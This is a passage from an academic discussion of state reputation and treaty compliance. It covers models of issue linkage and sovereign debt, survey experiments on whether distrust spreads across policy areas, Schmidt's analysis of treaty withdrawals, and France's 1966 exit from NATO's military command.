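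Linking two agreements can strengthen both if a state gains less from breaking them together than the sum of what it would gain from breaking each alone. In Limão's model, this can happen with a tariff and a pollution tax on the same product. A higher tariff expands domestic production, and with it pollution, so the government gains less from cutting the pollution tax at the same time. This requires that pollution crosses borders, that governments care enough about it, and that the industries competing with imports are not too powerful politically. In the two-treaty example, the joint gain might be 13 instead of 14. It could not fall below 12, because a state can gain that much by cheating on A alone. Breaking an arms limit probably has little effect on what a state gains from breaking a tariff agreement, so adding the separate gains is the safer estimate for that pair.

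Spagnolo (1999), in *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation*, draws a similar distinction. Linking separate issues moves slack enforcement power from one to another, while linking issues that are substitutes increases the total. Linking complements reduces the total, and governments may then cooperate better by delegating each issue to an independent agency with its own aims. Currarini and Marchiori (2022), who study how states form coalitions, are more pessimistic about linking unrelated issues. They find that it lowers welfare unless members can exclude outsiders almost completely from the benefits of the less critical issue. A trade preference comes close to meeting that condition because members can withhold it from outsiders, which they cannot do with cleaner air.

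False alarms are another drawback of linking agreements. Thomas imagines two markets, each with one chance in four of a slump that firms cannot tell apart from cheating. Applied to treaties, each would have a 25 per cent chance of collapsing because of a mistaken accusation. Both treaties survive 56 per cent of the time, whether or not they are linked. If they are separate, one survives 38 per cent of the time and both collapse only 6 per cent of the time. If a false alarm in either one ends both, both collapse 44 per cent of the time. Thomas says that these strategies are too simple, and his full model allows firms to reserve the harshest punishment for when both markets go wrong. Even so, he finds that linking a market where firms see everything to one with frequent slumps can be less profitable than keeping them apart. By analogy, governments that tie a well-monitored trade agreement to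 an arms limit that inspectors can barely verify expose the trade agreement to the inspectors' mistakes.

### Debt and the value of other relationships

Penalties can also spread without any prior agreement, if a breach changes what partners believe. Cole and Kehoe (1997), in *Models of Sovereign Debt*, work out how much this affects a government's willingness to repay loans. They start from a puzzle that Jeremy Bulow and Kenneth Rogoff posed in 1989. The usual explanation was that governments repay because defaulters cannot borrow again, but Bulow and Rogoff showed that a defaulter may not need to.

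Suppose a government borrows 1 to fund a project and owes 1.1 when the project pays out a year later. If it defaults, it can deposit about 0.91 abroad at the same 10 per cent interest, and the deposit will grow to 1 by the time the next project starts a year later. It keeps the remaining 0.19 and never has to borrow again. In every later round it sets aside 0.91, whereas a borrower that repaid its loans would pay 1.1. Bankers who foresee this will lend almost nothing. The argument depends on foreign banks accepting a defaulter's deposits. Cole and Kehoe call such banks "Swiss bankers".

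Adding a second group of lenders does not help deter default. Even if defaulting on one group ruins the government's reputation with the other, a government that defaults will default on both, which doubles its gains as well as its losses. This is the same irrelevance result, in a model where punishment works through lenders' beliefs.

The outcome changes when Cole and Kehoe add a relationship that benefits the government every year and that savings cannot replace. Their main example is investors who must commit money or effort before they know how heavily the government will tax them, such as a foreign company drilling for oil or a local family opening a tortilla shop. A default saves the government one loan repayment, but if it also drives the investors away, the government loses their taxes every year afterward. A patient government with enough at stake will therefore repay, so bankers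 can safely lend it as much as they would lend a government that could not default. In the model, this lasts until a fixed number of periods before the end, when too few remain for the relationship to be worth protecting. Cole and Kehoe get the same result if the second relationship is a mutual defence pact.

An oil company needs a reason to leave a country because its government defaulted on a bank loan. Cole and Kehoe provide one by assuming that people see a small chance that the government is "honest", meaning that it would suffer greatly from breaking any contract, with anyone. An honest government never defaults, so a single default proves that this one is not honest, and neither bankers nor investors will deal with it again. The initial chance can be tiny if the relationship will last long enough. Cole and Kehoe concede that other kinds of doubt about a government would not spread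 from one relationship to another in this way, but the possibility that it is honest in their sense is enough for their result.

This assumption implies that a state has a general reputation, an idea Downs and Jones reject. It also makes a breach the strongest possible evidence that a government is not the honest type, since the honest type does not break a contract under any pressure. The model also assumes that the damage is permanent. In a later model, presented in *Reputation and Sovereign Default* (Amador and Phelan, 2018), a government can switch back and forth between a type that cannot default and one that can, so a single default need not settle lenders' opinion permanently.

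Cole and Kehoe illustrate their idea with Peru. Alan García became president in 1985, limited payments on the foreign debt to 10 per cent of exports, and revoked the contracts of foreign oil companies. Capital flight accelerated, and in 1987 he announced a plan to nationalise banks and insurance companies. Cole and Kehoe conclude that his first actions had damaged his reputation for respecting property and contracts, and that investors were right to be afraid. But García broke with lenders and oil companies at about the same time, so the capital flight can't be attributed to the default alone. A segmented reputation, covering only how Peru treated investors, would explain it equally well. Nothing in the episode suggests that Peru's military or environmental partners trusted it less.

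### Why a bystander would punish

In the example of treaties A and B, both treaties were with the same partner. If B is instead with a third country, that country has to end a good agreement to punish a breach that did it no harm. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) examines this problem for people who keep changing partners and may never meet the same one twice. They can still sustain cooperation if someone who cheats one person is punished by others.

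Kandori gives an example in which punishment by third parties deters cheating even though each person knows only their own experience. A person who has been cheated starts cheating new partners, who then do the same to theirs, until the cheating comes back to the person who started it. Fear of setting this off keeps everyone honest, but a single mistake can also set it off. Sugaya and Wolitzky discuss this fragility and a reply by the economist Glenn Ellison, who found a version that survives random mistakes. Ellison conceded that it would still fail if a single "crazy" player always cheated. Governments seem unlikely to behave this way in any case, since a state whose arms treaty has been violated has no reason to break its fishing agreement with an innocent neighbour.

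Kandori's other result is closer to how states might act. Each member of the community carries a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, which the community updates by a known rule. A bystander then needs to know only its partner's label, not its history. Such labels let a community sustain any outcome that benefits all its members. Acemoglu and Wolitzky, in *Sustaining Cooperation*, similarly associate exclusion with small groups whose members can see accurately what the others do, and the spread of bad conduct with large groups that have little information. Exclusion looks feasible among only about two hundred states, but they often can't agree on whether a breach took place. Somebody has to assign the labels, and the labels have to distinguish a state that suspended trade as a punishment from one that simply broke a trade agreement.

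Bystanders also have to want to punish. Suppose twenty states trade with a violator, and suspending trade for a year costs each of them 1. The deterrence from each suspension is worth 3 to the group, or 0.15 to each member. If all twenty suspend trade, each loses 1 and gains 3. But a state that keeps trading saves 1 and loses only 0.15, so it is better off by 0.85 whatever the others do. It may also pick up some of the business the others give up. No state will punish the violator if they all reason this way.

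Labels can solve this free-rider problem if a state that fails to punish a violator also gets a bad label. With the multiplier of 9, losing as little as 0.1 every year from then on would be equivalent to losing 0.9 today, slightly more than the state gained by not punishing. The same rule applies to any state that fails to punish the shirker, so no separate enforcer is needed at each level. But governments must accept that trading with a violator is itself an offence. The World Trade Organization does not go nearly so far, since it authorises the injured party to retaliate but does not require other members to do anything.

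Even the injured party may not carry out a threat if doing so means losing a useful treaty. The table assumes that a state expecting to lose both treaties will cheat on both. A state that doubts the threat will instead break A and comply fully with B, so that its partner can punish it only by ending a treaty that is working. Ending B would be rational if each side expected the other to stop observing it, because neither gains by observing it alone. But both would do better to agree to keep observing B, like the oil producers in Downs and Jones's example. Limão assumes that the threat is credible. He acknowledges that the chance to renegotiate usually reduces how much cooperation governments can enforce, but expects it to affect linked and separate agreements alike. That may be good enough for comparing the two, but linkage still deters less than the table suggests.

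Partners might find it easier to suspend the treaties than to end them, but a short suspension would not deter the breach in this example. To outweigh a gain of 14, they would have to suspend both A and B for fifteen years, and few governments could promise that on behalf of their successors.

A threat is easier to believe if carrying it out does the punisher little harm. A country that stops protecting foreign patents may even save money, while one that raises tariffs makes its own consumers pay more. This helps to explain why permission to ignore intellectual property rules could be useful to a small economy like Ecuador's. Partners of a very large economy will seldom find a penalty that harms that economy more than themselves. The bankers in Cole and Kehoe's model don't have this problem, because they save money by refusing to lend to a government they expect to default.

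## What survey experiments show about the spread of distrust

Survey experiments can measure how much a breach in one field lowers ordinary people's trust in another, which theory cannot settle. Researchers randomly assign respondents to read either that a state broke a treaty or that it complied, then ask both groups about the state's next promise. Any difference between the groups beyond sampling error is an effect of the news. These experiments help estimate *b*, the chance that a partner who believes news of a breach will trust the state less, although the respondents are citizens rather than governments.

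### Prisoners, artifacts and tariffs

Matthew Dale Kim's *Reputation and Compliance with International Human Rights Law* (2019) came closest to testing spillover directly. Kim surveyed 1,098 Americans in October 2016 and 1,000 South Koreans that November. The Americans read that their ally South Korea had promised in a security treaty with the United States not to mistreat prisoners of war. Some read that an independent organisation had reported that South Korea violated the treaty in its treatment of captured North Korean special forces, and others read that it had reported compliance. They then read that the United States was considering a new agreement that would forbid South Korea to destroy historical artifacts and monuments in wartime, and rated how likely South Korea was to keep it.

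Kim used a real country so that respondents would draw on opinions they already had. If he had invented a country, respondents would have known almost nothing about it except the breach, and the breach's effect would have looked too large. South Korea suited the story because it keeps its treatment of captured agents secret and has an obvious motive to press them for information.

Americans who read about the violation rated South Korea's compliance with the artifact treaty 23.3 percentage points lower than those who read that it had complied. Kim converted these ratings from a seven-step scale, on which the difference is about one and a half steps. Every group read a report on South Korea's conduct, so part of the difference may be trust it gained by complying rather than trust it lost by cheating. The whole difference still matters to a government deciding whether to comply or cheat if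 inspectors would have confirmed its compliance.

Kim then compared three groups who had all read about the violation. One judged a new treaty on prisoners, one judged the artifact treaty, and one judged a trade agreement against tariffs on certain American exports. Belief that South Korea would comply was 4.7 points higher for artifacts than for prisoners, and 10.0 points higher for tariffs than for artifacts, both statistically significant differences. Distrust seems to weaken as the new treaty's subject becomes less related to that of the broken treaty, much as Guzman expected.

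However, only the artifact treaty had a comparison group that read about compliance. Nobody judged a tariff treaty after reading that South Korea had treated its prisoners well, so the spillover into trade is an inference. If Americans would have trusted a compliant South Korea equally on all three treaties, the breach lowered their belief about tariffs by 13.3 points (23.3 minus 10.0). The table makes the same assumption for the other results, including those from South Korea.

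| New treaty | Fall in Americans' belief that South Korea will comply | Fall in the belief that South Koreans attribute to Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoners of war | 28.0 (inferred) | 18.5 (inferred) |
| Wartime artifacts | 23.3 (measured) | 12.6 (measured) |
| Tariffs | 13.3 (inferred) | 10.9 (inferred) |

On these figures, nearly half of the distrust about prisoners carried over to trade, but a modest error in the assumption would change that result substantially. If Americans would have trusted a compliant South Korea 10 points more on tariffs than on artifacts, the breach reduced trust equally on both. If they would have trusted it 13 points less on tariffs, almost none of the distrust carried over to trade.

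Kim asked respondents to explain their answers. Americans who were more optimistic about the less related treaties tended to write that the issues were separate, and they seldom wrote that one treaty was easier to keep than another. One called the treatment of North Korean prisoners "unrelated" to the new agreement. Kim found a few signs that expectations also depended on a treaty's subject. The explanations make it more likely that distrust really faded, but they cannot show by how much.

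Survey experiments with 4,181 people in the United States and China also suggest some spillover into trade. Respondents' views on trade cooperation depended partly on what they read about the other country's conduct in military affairs and human rights. Negative accounts of a partner's past affected opinion more than positive ones, regardless of which country the partner was. Some of this effect may be linkage rather than distrust.

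Two details of Kim's story limit what it can show about reputation in general. The respondents were American, and the United States was a party to the broken treaty. People in countries outside the treaty might care less about the violation. In the story, the artifact and tariff agreements also had monitors described as good at catching violations. Respondents might have been more suspicious if the state could expect to cheat unnoticed.

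### What South Koreans expected Americans to think

The South Koreans read the same story about their own country, but Kim asked them how likely Americans were to believe that South Korea would keep the new agreement, a measure of second-order beliefs. Reading about the violation lowered their estimates by 12.6 points for the artifact treaty. They expected Americans to be 5.9 points more trusting about artifacts than about prisoners. They also expected 1.7 points more trust about tariffs than about artifacts, but that difference was not statistically significant. One respondent wrote that South Korea had "already lost their trust."

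Kim concludes that citizens may exaggerate how far distrust spreads, because Americans were noticeably more trusting on tariffs than on artifacts and South Koreans did not expect this difference. Kim warns against comparing the size of the effects in the two countries, since translation and many other differences could have influenced them. If the sizes are compared anyway, South Koreans did not overestimate the damage to trade. They expected a fall of about 11 points, and the inferred fall among Americans was about 13. The same comparison suggests that they underestimated the damage closer to the breach.

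People may expect distrust to spread further than it does because they worry more about their own reputation than they judge others by theirs. Kim had predicted something like this from research on resolve, where Tang described a "cult of reputation" among leaders who worry that others will judge them by their past but seldom judge others that way. Americans may also have made excuses for an ally. South Korea depends on the United States for its defence, and its citizens had more reason to fear losing American trust than Americans had to worry about one junior ally among many. Or the two publics may differ in how closely they connect issues. To rule that out, researchers would have to ask the same public both questions, for instance by asking Americans what they think of a foreign violator and what they think foreigners would make of an American violation.

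Exaggerated fears could still deter violations, because a government acts on its own estimate of the response. Suppose a breach would lower a partner's trust in a government on trade by 13 points, but the government expects a 23-point drop, as large as for a closely related treaty. It may then decide not to cheat because it overestimates the loss. Voters also matter in Kim's account. If they think breaking one treaty will make their country lose other agreements, they have a reason to demand compliance, even if foreign partners would have been forgiving.

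However, voters can't object to a secret violation until someone exposes it, so their opinion deters secret cheating only if leaders worry about exposure. Otherwise, deterrence depends on what the leaders themselves expect. Exaggerated fears may also fade. A government that breaks a treaty and finds its trading partners still willing to sign agreements will be less afraid next time, and so will other governments watching.

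### Rivals, allies and promises of peace

In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) studied a different kind of promise, the assurance that accompanies a threat. A state that threatens another must also convince it that giving in will bring safety. Saddam Hussein, for example, had little reason to meet American demands in 2002 and 2003 if he thought Washington would overthrow him anyway. The researchers asked Americans about an imaginary confrontation with China, varying how powerful China was and whether it had shown restraint in the past.

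A reputation for restraint made China's assurance more credible by 0.29 to 0.35 points on a five-point scale, depending on the statistical model. Greater Chinese power made it less credible by 0.18 to 0.28 points, so China's record mattered at least as much as its strength. The record came from a different dispute but involved the same kind of promise. Cebul and colleagues therefore found that reputation carries over between disputes, but did not test whether it carries over between issue areas. In the version where China had a bad record, it had also behaved more aggressively, and some respondents may have reacted more to the aggression than to the broken promise.

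A later experiment separated the broken promise from the aggression. In May 2024, 1,515 American adults read that China or Japan had announced a massive military build-up in the 2030s. Half of them also read that the build-up departed from an earlier commitment, either China's "peaceful rise" or Japan's military restraint since the Second World War. The build-up was the same with or without this information, so any difference in trust came from the news about the promise. The researcher had registered the hypotheses and measures in advance, so they could not be chosen to fit the results.

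Respondents rated on a four-point scale how likely they would be to believe the country's future commitments. News of the broken commitment lowered China's average by 0.40 points and Japan's by 0.16, from 3.07 to 2.91. The share of respondents likely to believe future commitments fell by 18 percentage points for China and by 5 for Japan, though the drop for Japan was not quite statistically significant. The difference between the two countries was significant on both measures.

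This result fits Mercer's claim that people blame a rival's character and excuse an ally. But Americans may also have welcomed Japanese rearmament and seen little wrong in abandoning a promise not to rearm. The experiment also cannot rule out that respondents' different starting opinions of the two countries affected the result. The difference matters because a violator with a mediocre record of compliance could expect leniency from old friends if they judge by alignment, but not if they judge by the record.

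The same survey suggests that distrust may not make people less willing to cooperate. News of the broken commitment had no significant effect on whether respondents wanted their government to work with China or Japan, but it did lower their trust in both governments and their support for Japan's new policy. China did not clearly suffer more than Japan on any of these additional measures. In the formula for expected reputational cost, *b* was well above zero, but *r*, the chance that lower trust leads to refusal or tougher terms, may have been small. However, the question about working together was general, so respondents who wanted to cooperate might still have insisted on stricter inspections.

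### Similar costs in unlike situations

As Kim's treaties became less related in subject to the broken one, the reasons a state might have for breaking them changed too. A war could tempt a state both to abuse prisoners and to shell a monument where enemy troops were sheltering, but a government is tempted to raise tariffs for other reasons. His results therefore can't show whether Americans were judging by the treaty's subject or, as Downs and Jones's theory would require, by the burden of keeping it.

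*The Domestic Sources of International Reputation* (Goldfien, Joseph and McManus 2022) separated the effects of subject and cost more fully, although it studied resolve, not compliance. It examined whether a leader's behaviour at home affects how foreigners expect that leader to act in a military crisis. When Ronald Reagan dismissed 11,345 striking air traffic controllers in 1981, his national security adviser called it the president's first foreign policy decision. An aide to the Speaker of the House later reported that Soviet officials had been impressed.

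In their model, an observer learns from a leader's earlier choice only if the costs of standing firm were similar enough to those of fighting in a crisis and the choice mattered enough to the leader. Similarity is the probability that the costs are the same in both situations. If that probability is too low, observers learn nothing, however important the choice was. Importance matters because a weak leader might stand firm on a minor matter just to look tough, but when a great deal is at stake, the leader is more likely to act on the costs and benefits at hand.

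To test this, Goldfien and colleagues showed 1,878 Americans a series of imaginary leaders of a country called Arcadia, which was in a dispute with the United States over a sea route. Each leader had a random combination of past choices, and respondents judged whether the leader would send in the navy. The effects on the share who thought so were as follows:

| The leader's past choice | Increase in expected use of force |
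|---|---|
| Gave a controversial speech at a university | about 2 points |
| Refused to compromise over a major domestic policy | 7 points |
| Came to power by a violent coup | 11 points |
| Used force against protesters | 24 points |
| Fought in an earlier international crisis | 26 points |

The effect of repressing protests was statistically indistinguishable from that of fighting in an earlier crisis. Protests at home and a naval dispute differ in subject at least as much as prisoners and tariffs do, but both require a leader to accept deaths. In a smaller follow-up with 486 respondents and China in place of Arcadia, no single domestic choice had as much effect as a past crisis. However, choices with higher stakes and sacrifices more similar to those in a crisis again had larger effects.

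If people judge compliance as they judge resolve, a breach would reduce trust in any agreement that is hard to keep for similar reasons, even one on a very different subject. A state that broke an environmental treaty to protect jobs in heavy industry might lose trust on steel tariffs but keep it on wildlife. The analogy is imperfect because governments want to appear both resolute and reliable. A leader might fight to seem tough, and a state might comply just to be seen complying, so both acts are ambiguous. Hardly any government breaks a treaty to seem unreliable, so a breach may be more informative than either. To separate the effect of a treaty's subject from the effect of what makes it hard to keep, researchers would need to vary the two independently. They could, for instance, use a security treaty that is easy to keep and a trade treaty that is hard to keep for the same reasons as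 the one already broken.

### Contesting the accusation

Accused governments usually respond, and their responses can reduce the cost at more than one step. Denying the facts lowers *p*, the chance that others learn of the breach and believe it. A government can also admit the facts and plead exceptional circumstances. This plea is meant to lower *b* by suggesting that almost any other government would have done the same, and it leaves *p* unchanged.

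Morse and Pratt (2025), in *Smoke and Mirrors*, tested how a government's response to accusations of military aggression and human rights abuses affects support for punishing it. They surveyed members of the American public and foreign policy professionals from around the world, whom they recruited through LinkedIn. Denials and claims that special circumstances made the law inapplicable both reduced Americans' support for punishment. Attacks on the legitimacy of the law itself had no significant effect. The professionals reacted much as the public did, though there were tentative signs of differences between richer and poorer regions.

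The researchers also added rebuttals by international organisations, which fully cancelled the effect of a denial but only partly cancelled the effect of an appeal to special circumstances. An inspectorate can show that prisoners died in custody more easily than it can show that the government had no good reason to treat an emergency as an exception. Clear exceptions in the treaty's text might help, because observers could check the government's excuse against them. These results are only indirect evidence about reputation, because Morse and Pratt measured support for punishment. Someone who thinks a government had an excuse may oppose sanctions and still expect it to break its word again.

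Morse and Pratt's earlier study, *Strategies of Contestation* (2022), looked at the violator's own citizens. In it, 2,529 people in the United States read that an expert body had found a future American government in breach of a treaty. The government had imposed forbidden tariffs, failed to destroy a stock of chemical weapons, or handed someone over to a country that then tortured them. Depending on the version, it kept silent, apologised or recommitted itself to the rules, blamed and fired a low-level official, or attacked the accusation by appealing to the national interest or denying the experts' authority.

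Governments have used all three kinds of response. Sweden apologised and paid compensation after violating international law on torture in 2001. The Bush administration blamed the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib on a few American troops, and the Trump administration attacked the International Criminal Court when its prosecutor sought to investigate alleged American war crimes in Afghanistan.

In the experiment, every response won the government more support at home than silence did. An apology or a promise to do better raised its rating for lawfulness by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. More than 60 per cent of respondents thought a silent government was likely to violate international law again, compared with 45 per cent when it apologised or promised to do better. Blaming an official moderately improved every part of the government's image. Attacking the accusation raised the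 government's rating for looking after its citizens by about 0.4 points, but made people more likely to expect further violations. The effects were similar whether the accusation concerned torture, trade or chemical weapons.

A government may therefore have to choose between its standing with supporters and its reputation for compliance. Hawkish respondents gave the government less credit for lawfulness than others did, so a leader who relied on their votes would gain less by atoning. Foreign governments would hear the same speech as the voters. If they reacted as the American respondents did, a leader who attacked the treaty body to please supporters would gain at home but make the breach more damaging to foreign trust than it had to be.

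No response did as well as a later finding that the government had complied after all. Morse and Pratt point out that this comparison may overstate the benefit of compliance, because people may give extra credit to a government that has been wrongly accused. Evidence on whether voters punish broken promises is also mixed. Levy and colleagues found in 2015 that Americans disapproved of a president who promised to stay out of a conflict and then entered it, but a later replication did not find this effect.

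Leaders can contest whether a vague treaty was violated at all. Reiter and Greenhill (2024), in *Manipulating Public Beliefs about Alliance Compliance*, use two survey experiments on American adults to argue that flexible wording in alliance treaties lets leaders shape what the public thinks the treaties require. In the story Kim gave his respondents, a neutral organisation had reported the violation and nobody disputed it. His 23.3 points therefore probably overstate the damage from a breach whose facts or meaning are in dispute.

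### Citizens and officials

Citizens are often a reasonable substitute for officials in experiments. Goldfien and colleagues cite a comparison by Joshua Kertzer of 162 effects from 48 pairs of experiments, each pair covering a public and an elite sample. In 88 per cent of cases the two groups' reactions were statistically indistinguishable. Many of the exceptions came from experiments in which officials and citizens tried to judge each other's behaviour or beliefs. This is some reason for caution about the South Korean result, which depends on how well people guess what another group thinks. Diplomats who talk to American officials every week might guess better than the public, or they might worry even more.

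In an experiment with 95 senior policy figures in the United States, participants were less willing to join international agreements when defection seemed more likely. This suggests that *r* is above zero for people who make such decisions. But their doubts were about future compliance with the agreement on offer. None of the experiments described here asked officials to judge a state's promises in one field after it had broken a treaty in another.

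Officials would also start with more information. Most Americans know almost nothing about South Korea's record on tariffs, so a story about prisoners is much of the evidence they have. Suppose that observers judge a state by the share of its known promises that it has kept, and count a broken promise about prisoners as fully relevant to trade. After the breach, a citizen who knew of four kept promises would see a record of 80 per cent, while a trade ministry that knew of fifty would see one of 98 per cent. The figures are invented, but they suggest that public samples exaggerate the spillover when a state has a long record in the field to which distrust might spread. When the state has little record there, the public's reaction may be a better guide to how officials would react.

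The respondents also answered within minutes of reading a short story. As Kim notes, people outside a survey constantly receive other news, which can draw their attention away from a single violation. A government may decide on a trade agreement a year later, after an election or a war has changed its priorities. But a real scandal can also stay in the news for months as new evidence appears, while a respondent reads about it once. A single survey taken straight after the story cannot show whether distrust lasts long enough to affect a negotiation.

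These experiments also include few of the observers who matter most for reputation. Most of the respondents were American, and those in Kim's survey were judging a weaker ally. A great power's reputational costs would depend heavily on how dozens of smaller states responded when it broke a treaty. Survey respondents also lose nothing by saying they doubt a country's word, whereas a trade minister who refuses an agreement has to answer to exporters.

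## How treaty partners respond when a state withdraws

Unlike surveys of the public, treaty records show what governments do after another state drops a commitment. Members of the United Nations must register their treaties with its Secretariat, so the register holds tens of thousands of dated decisions to join or leave. Averell Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* (2023) uses it to test whether governments enter fewer treaties with a state that has withdrawn from one. Nearly all the withdrawals in the register were open and lawful, so they show how partners respond to withdrawal, and only indirectly how they would respond to cheating.

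### Comparing members with non-members

Schmidt collected data on 2,579 multilateral treaties and the actions states took on them from 1945 to 2010, including 74,255 ratifications and 1,430 withdrawals. Only 572 of the withdrawals were unilateral. Many others were coordinated, as when the members of the Warsaw Pact dissolved it in 1991. Schmidt concentrated on the 222 cases in which a state was the first to leave its treaty, because one exit can prompt others, and partners who expect the next one may change their behaviour in advance.

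For each pair of states, Schmidt counted the treaties one state ratified each year to which the other already belonged. In 1975, for example, Canada ratified four treaties to which the United States was already a party. Governments that have become wary of a state should be slower to enter treaties that bind them to it.

The count could also fall because few new treaties were available to ratify that year. Schmidt therefore used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in the count among members of the abandoned treaty with the change among non-members. In Schmidt's illustration, state C leaves a treaty that two of the other states had joined and four had not. The table shows the average number of treaties each group ratified with C.

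| Group | Before C's exit | After C's exit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two members | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Four non-members | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Ratifications fell by 0.5 even among non-members. If members' ratifications would have fallen by the same amount without C's exit, the exit accounts for the remaining 0.5 of their decline. To make that assumption more plausible, Schmidt matched each member with up to five non-members that, over the previous four years, had similar trade with the exiting state, shared a similar number of treaties with it and joined new ones at a similar rate. Schmidt also matched them on power, democracy and other characteristics.

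Subtracting the non-members' reaction from the members' isolates the extra reaction of states that were in the treaty. If every government trusted C less, and members and non-members reduced cooperation with C equally, the result would show no effect. The non-members therefore have to be examined separately to detect a general loss of reputation.

### The size of the reaction

A treaty's remaining members ratified an average of 7.9 per cent fewer treaties with the exiting state over seven years, relative to non-members. The gap was 5.3 per cent one year after the exit and peaked at 9.8 per cent after four years. The average also appears in Schmidt's published abstract, but the one-year and four-year figures come from the conference version of the article.

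An average treaty in the data had about 25 members, and each had been joining the exiting state in 2.1 treaties a year. At that rate, the members together would have deposited 368 ratifications over seven years. A fall of 7.9 per cent means 29 fewer ratifications, or slightly more than one of the roughly fifteen treaties each member would otherwise have joined.

In Schmidt's before-and-after estimates, ratifications by non-members rose by about 1 per cent after a state withdrew, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. The margin of error for the six years after an exit runs from a fall of about 0.8 per cent to a rise of about 2.4 per cent. Any general loss of trust among outsiders was therefore probably too small to matter much for this kind of cooperation. Schmidt warns that these estimates have no comparison group, so an unrelated trend could be hiding a modest fall.

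An exit might also be a symptom of a relationship that was already failing, in which case other members should have started to pull back before it. Schmidt repeated the analysis with each exit dated one to five years early and found no consistent decline. After leaving, the exiting states joined fewer treaties themselves, but they didn't avoid their former co-members more than they avoided other states.

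The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. A more conventional regression, which adjusts for lasting differences between pairs of states but doesn't match members with similar non-members, shows a fall of only 2.0 to 3.4 per cent. With the fullest controls and the ten-year window that most of these regressions use, the fall is 2.4 per cent, which would mean about 9 missing ratifications instead of 29. The regression also shows roughly no effect for exits before 1980. Schmidt prefers the matched comparison because the conventional method can be biased when exits happen at different times. The matched estimates are negative in every period, but they too are strongest after the Soviet Union dissolved.

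Members reacted more strongly when an exit was prominent, as when a major power left, the treaty had at least 20 members, or the state was leaving the founding charter of an international organisation. For treaties with fewer than 19 members, Schmidt found no statistically significant relationship between exit and later cooperation.

### Spillover between groups of treaties

To see whether the reaction crosses issue areas, Schmidt divided the exits by whom they harm. A state that leaves a trade or security treaty can hurt the remaining members directly, by raising tariffs against them or by arming while they hold back. Leaving a human rights treaty mostly affects the state's own citizens, and the harm from leaving an environmental treaty usually falls on both members and non-members. Schmidt counted 129 exits from economic or security treaties and 112 from human rights or environmental ones,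 with some exits in both groups.

Exits from economic and security treaties and exits from human rights and environmental treaties each reduced members' later ratifications within the same group. Exits from economic and security treaties also reduced ratifications of human rights and environmental treaties. The effect in the opposite direction was weaker, and some of it seems to have begun before the exits.

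Some of this spillover came from treaties that belong to both groups. A convention on trade in an endangered species, for instance, could be classed as both economic and environmental. When Schmidt removed such treaties, 77 economic and security exits and 60 human rights and environmental exits remained, and the cross-group effects shrank. Exits from economic and security treaties still had some effect on the human rights and environmental group.

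Only nine of the 222 exits were from security treaties, compared with 121 from economic ones. The spillover finding is therefore mostly about states that left economic agreements. Schmidt's grouping also puts trade and security together, so a state that left an arms treaty and then lost trade agreements would count as a case of no spillover. The results don't show whether breaching a security treaty hurts a state's trade relations, a question that Kim's survey experiment addressed indirectly.

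### Damaged relations or higher stakes

Schmidt treats the difference between members and non-members as evidence against a purely reputational explanation. Withdrawal is public, so non-members learn the same thing as members. If both were reassessing the state's reliability, both should become less willing to make treaties with it. Schmidt argues instead that governments respond mainly to their own experience. Members had made a promise together with the state, and after it left they had to defend the treaty in public and deal with the quarrel that followed.

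Reactions to the American withdrawal from the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018 fit this account. Iran's president said the withdrawal had destroyed mutual trust. Other parties expressed disappointment and reaffirmed the deal. Japan, which was not a party, said only that it would be discouraging if the withdrawal made the agreement hard to continue. Malcolm Turnbull, the Australian prime minister, expressed regret but pointed out that Donald Trump had long promised to withdraw.

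Turnbull's remark suggests another explanation for the pattern in Schmidt's data, in which members reacted to the withdrawal and outsiders did not. In Guzman's model, an expected breach does little to change anyone's opinion. If hardly any government learned much about American reliability from the withdrawal, outsiders would have had little reason to react, but members would still have had reason to retaliate because they had lost something.

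A segmented reputation could produce the same pattern. When a state leaves a fishing treaty, for example, a coastal member should worry about the other fishing agreements it probably has with that state. A landlocked non-member may trade just as much with the state and share just as many treaties with it, so Schmidt's method would pair the two countries, but the non-member has no fishing agreements to worry about. Downs and Jones would expect only the coastal member to revise its beliefs. Schmidt concedes that members may differ from their matches in how important the treaty is to them.

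Material stakes probably do not fully explain these responses, because members also reacted to exits from human rights and environmental treaties. A government loses very little when another stops reporting to a human rights committee. But Schmidt's human rights category includes labour conventions, and a state that abandons a labour standard may undercut employers elsewhere. Governments that ratify a human rights treaty may also care more about its subject than those that do not, so they may be more offended when another state leaves.

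Outsiders might not have noticed many of these exits. Schmidt answers that, if so, the gap between members and non-members should be widest for small, obscure treaties, but it was wider for large ones. This is a good reply if the members of small treaties cared about the exits, but some of those treaties may have mattered so little that their own members did not react either.

Outsiders may also respond when a major power leaves a treaty, since non-members' ratifications seem to have dipped slightly after such exits. Schmidt mentions the dip to show that non-members had room to cut back. It is too small to be strong evidence, but a general reputation would predict it for the exits that most governments notice. On the whole, Schmidt's evidence counts against a strong general reputation but does little to undermine a segmented one.

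### France leaves NATO's military arrangements

One of the nine exits from security treaties came in March 1966, when President Charles de Gaulle announced that France was withdrawing from NATO's agreement on the status of allied forces but staying in the alliance. Allied troops had to leave France, and NATO's headquarters moved from Paris to Brussels. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, estimated that leaving would cost between $175 million and $275 million.

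France's withdrawal could not have been a great surprise. De Gaulle had said in February 1958 that he would quit NATO if he governed France. He pulled the French Mediterranean fleet out of NATO command in 1959, and NATO began preparing for his next move in summer 1965.

President Lyndon Johnson tried to prevent reprisals against France for withdrawing from NATO's military command. Before the formal announcement, the State Department told American missions to stay polite to France and avoid recriminations "no matter what the temptation". Officials were still furious. When de Gaulle told Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, that American troops must go, Rusk asked whether that included "the dead Americans in military cemeteries". Charles Bohlen, the ambassador in Paris, urged civility before the withdrawal but called for retribution afterward.

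In April, senior American officials decided to press West Germany to take a hard line over French troops stationed there. Germany was to demand that France guarantee the troops would serve NATO's needs and grant the other allies transit and overflight rights in France. Chancellor Ludwig Erhard welcomed the idea and compared de Gaulle's conduct to Hitler's during the Munich crisis. His foreign minister, Gerhard Schröder (no relation to the later chancellor), joked about cutting off the French troops' water and electricity.

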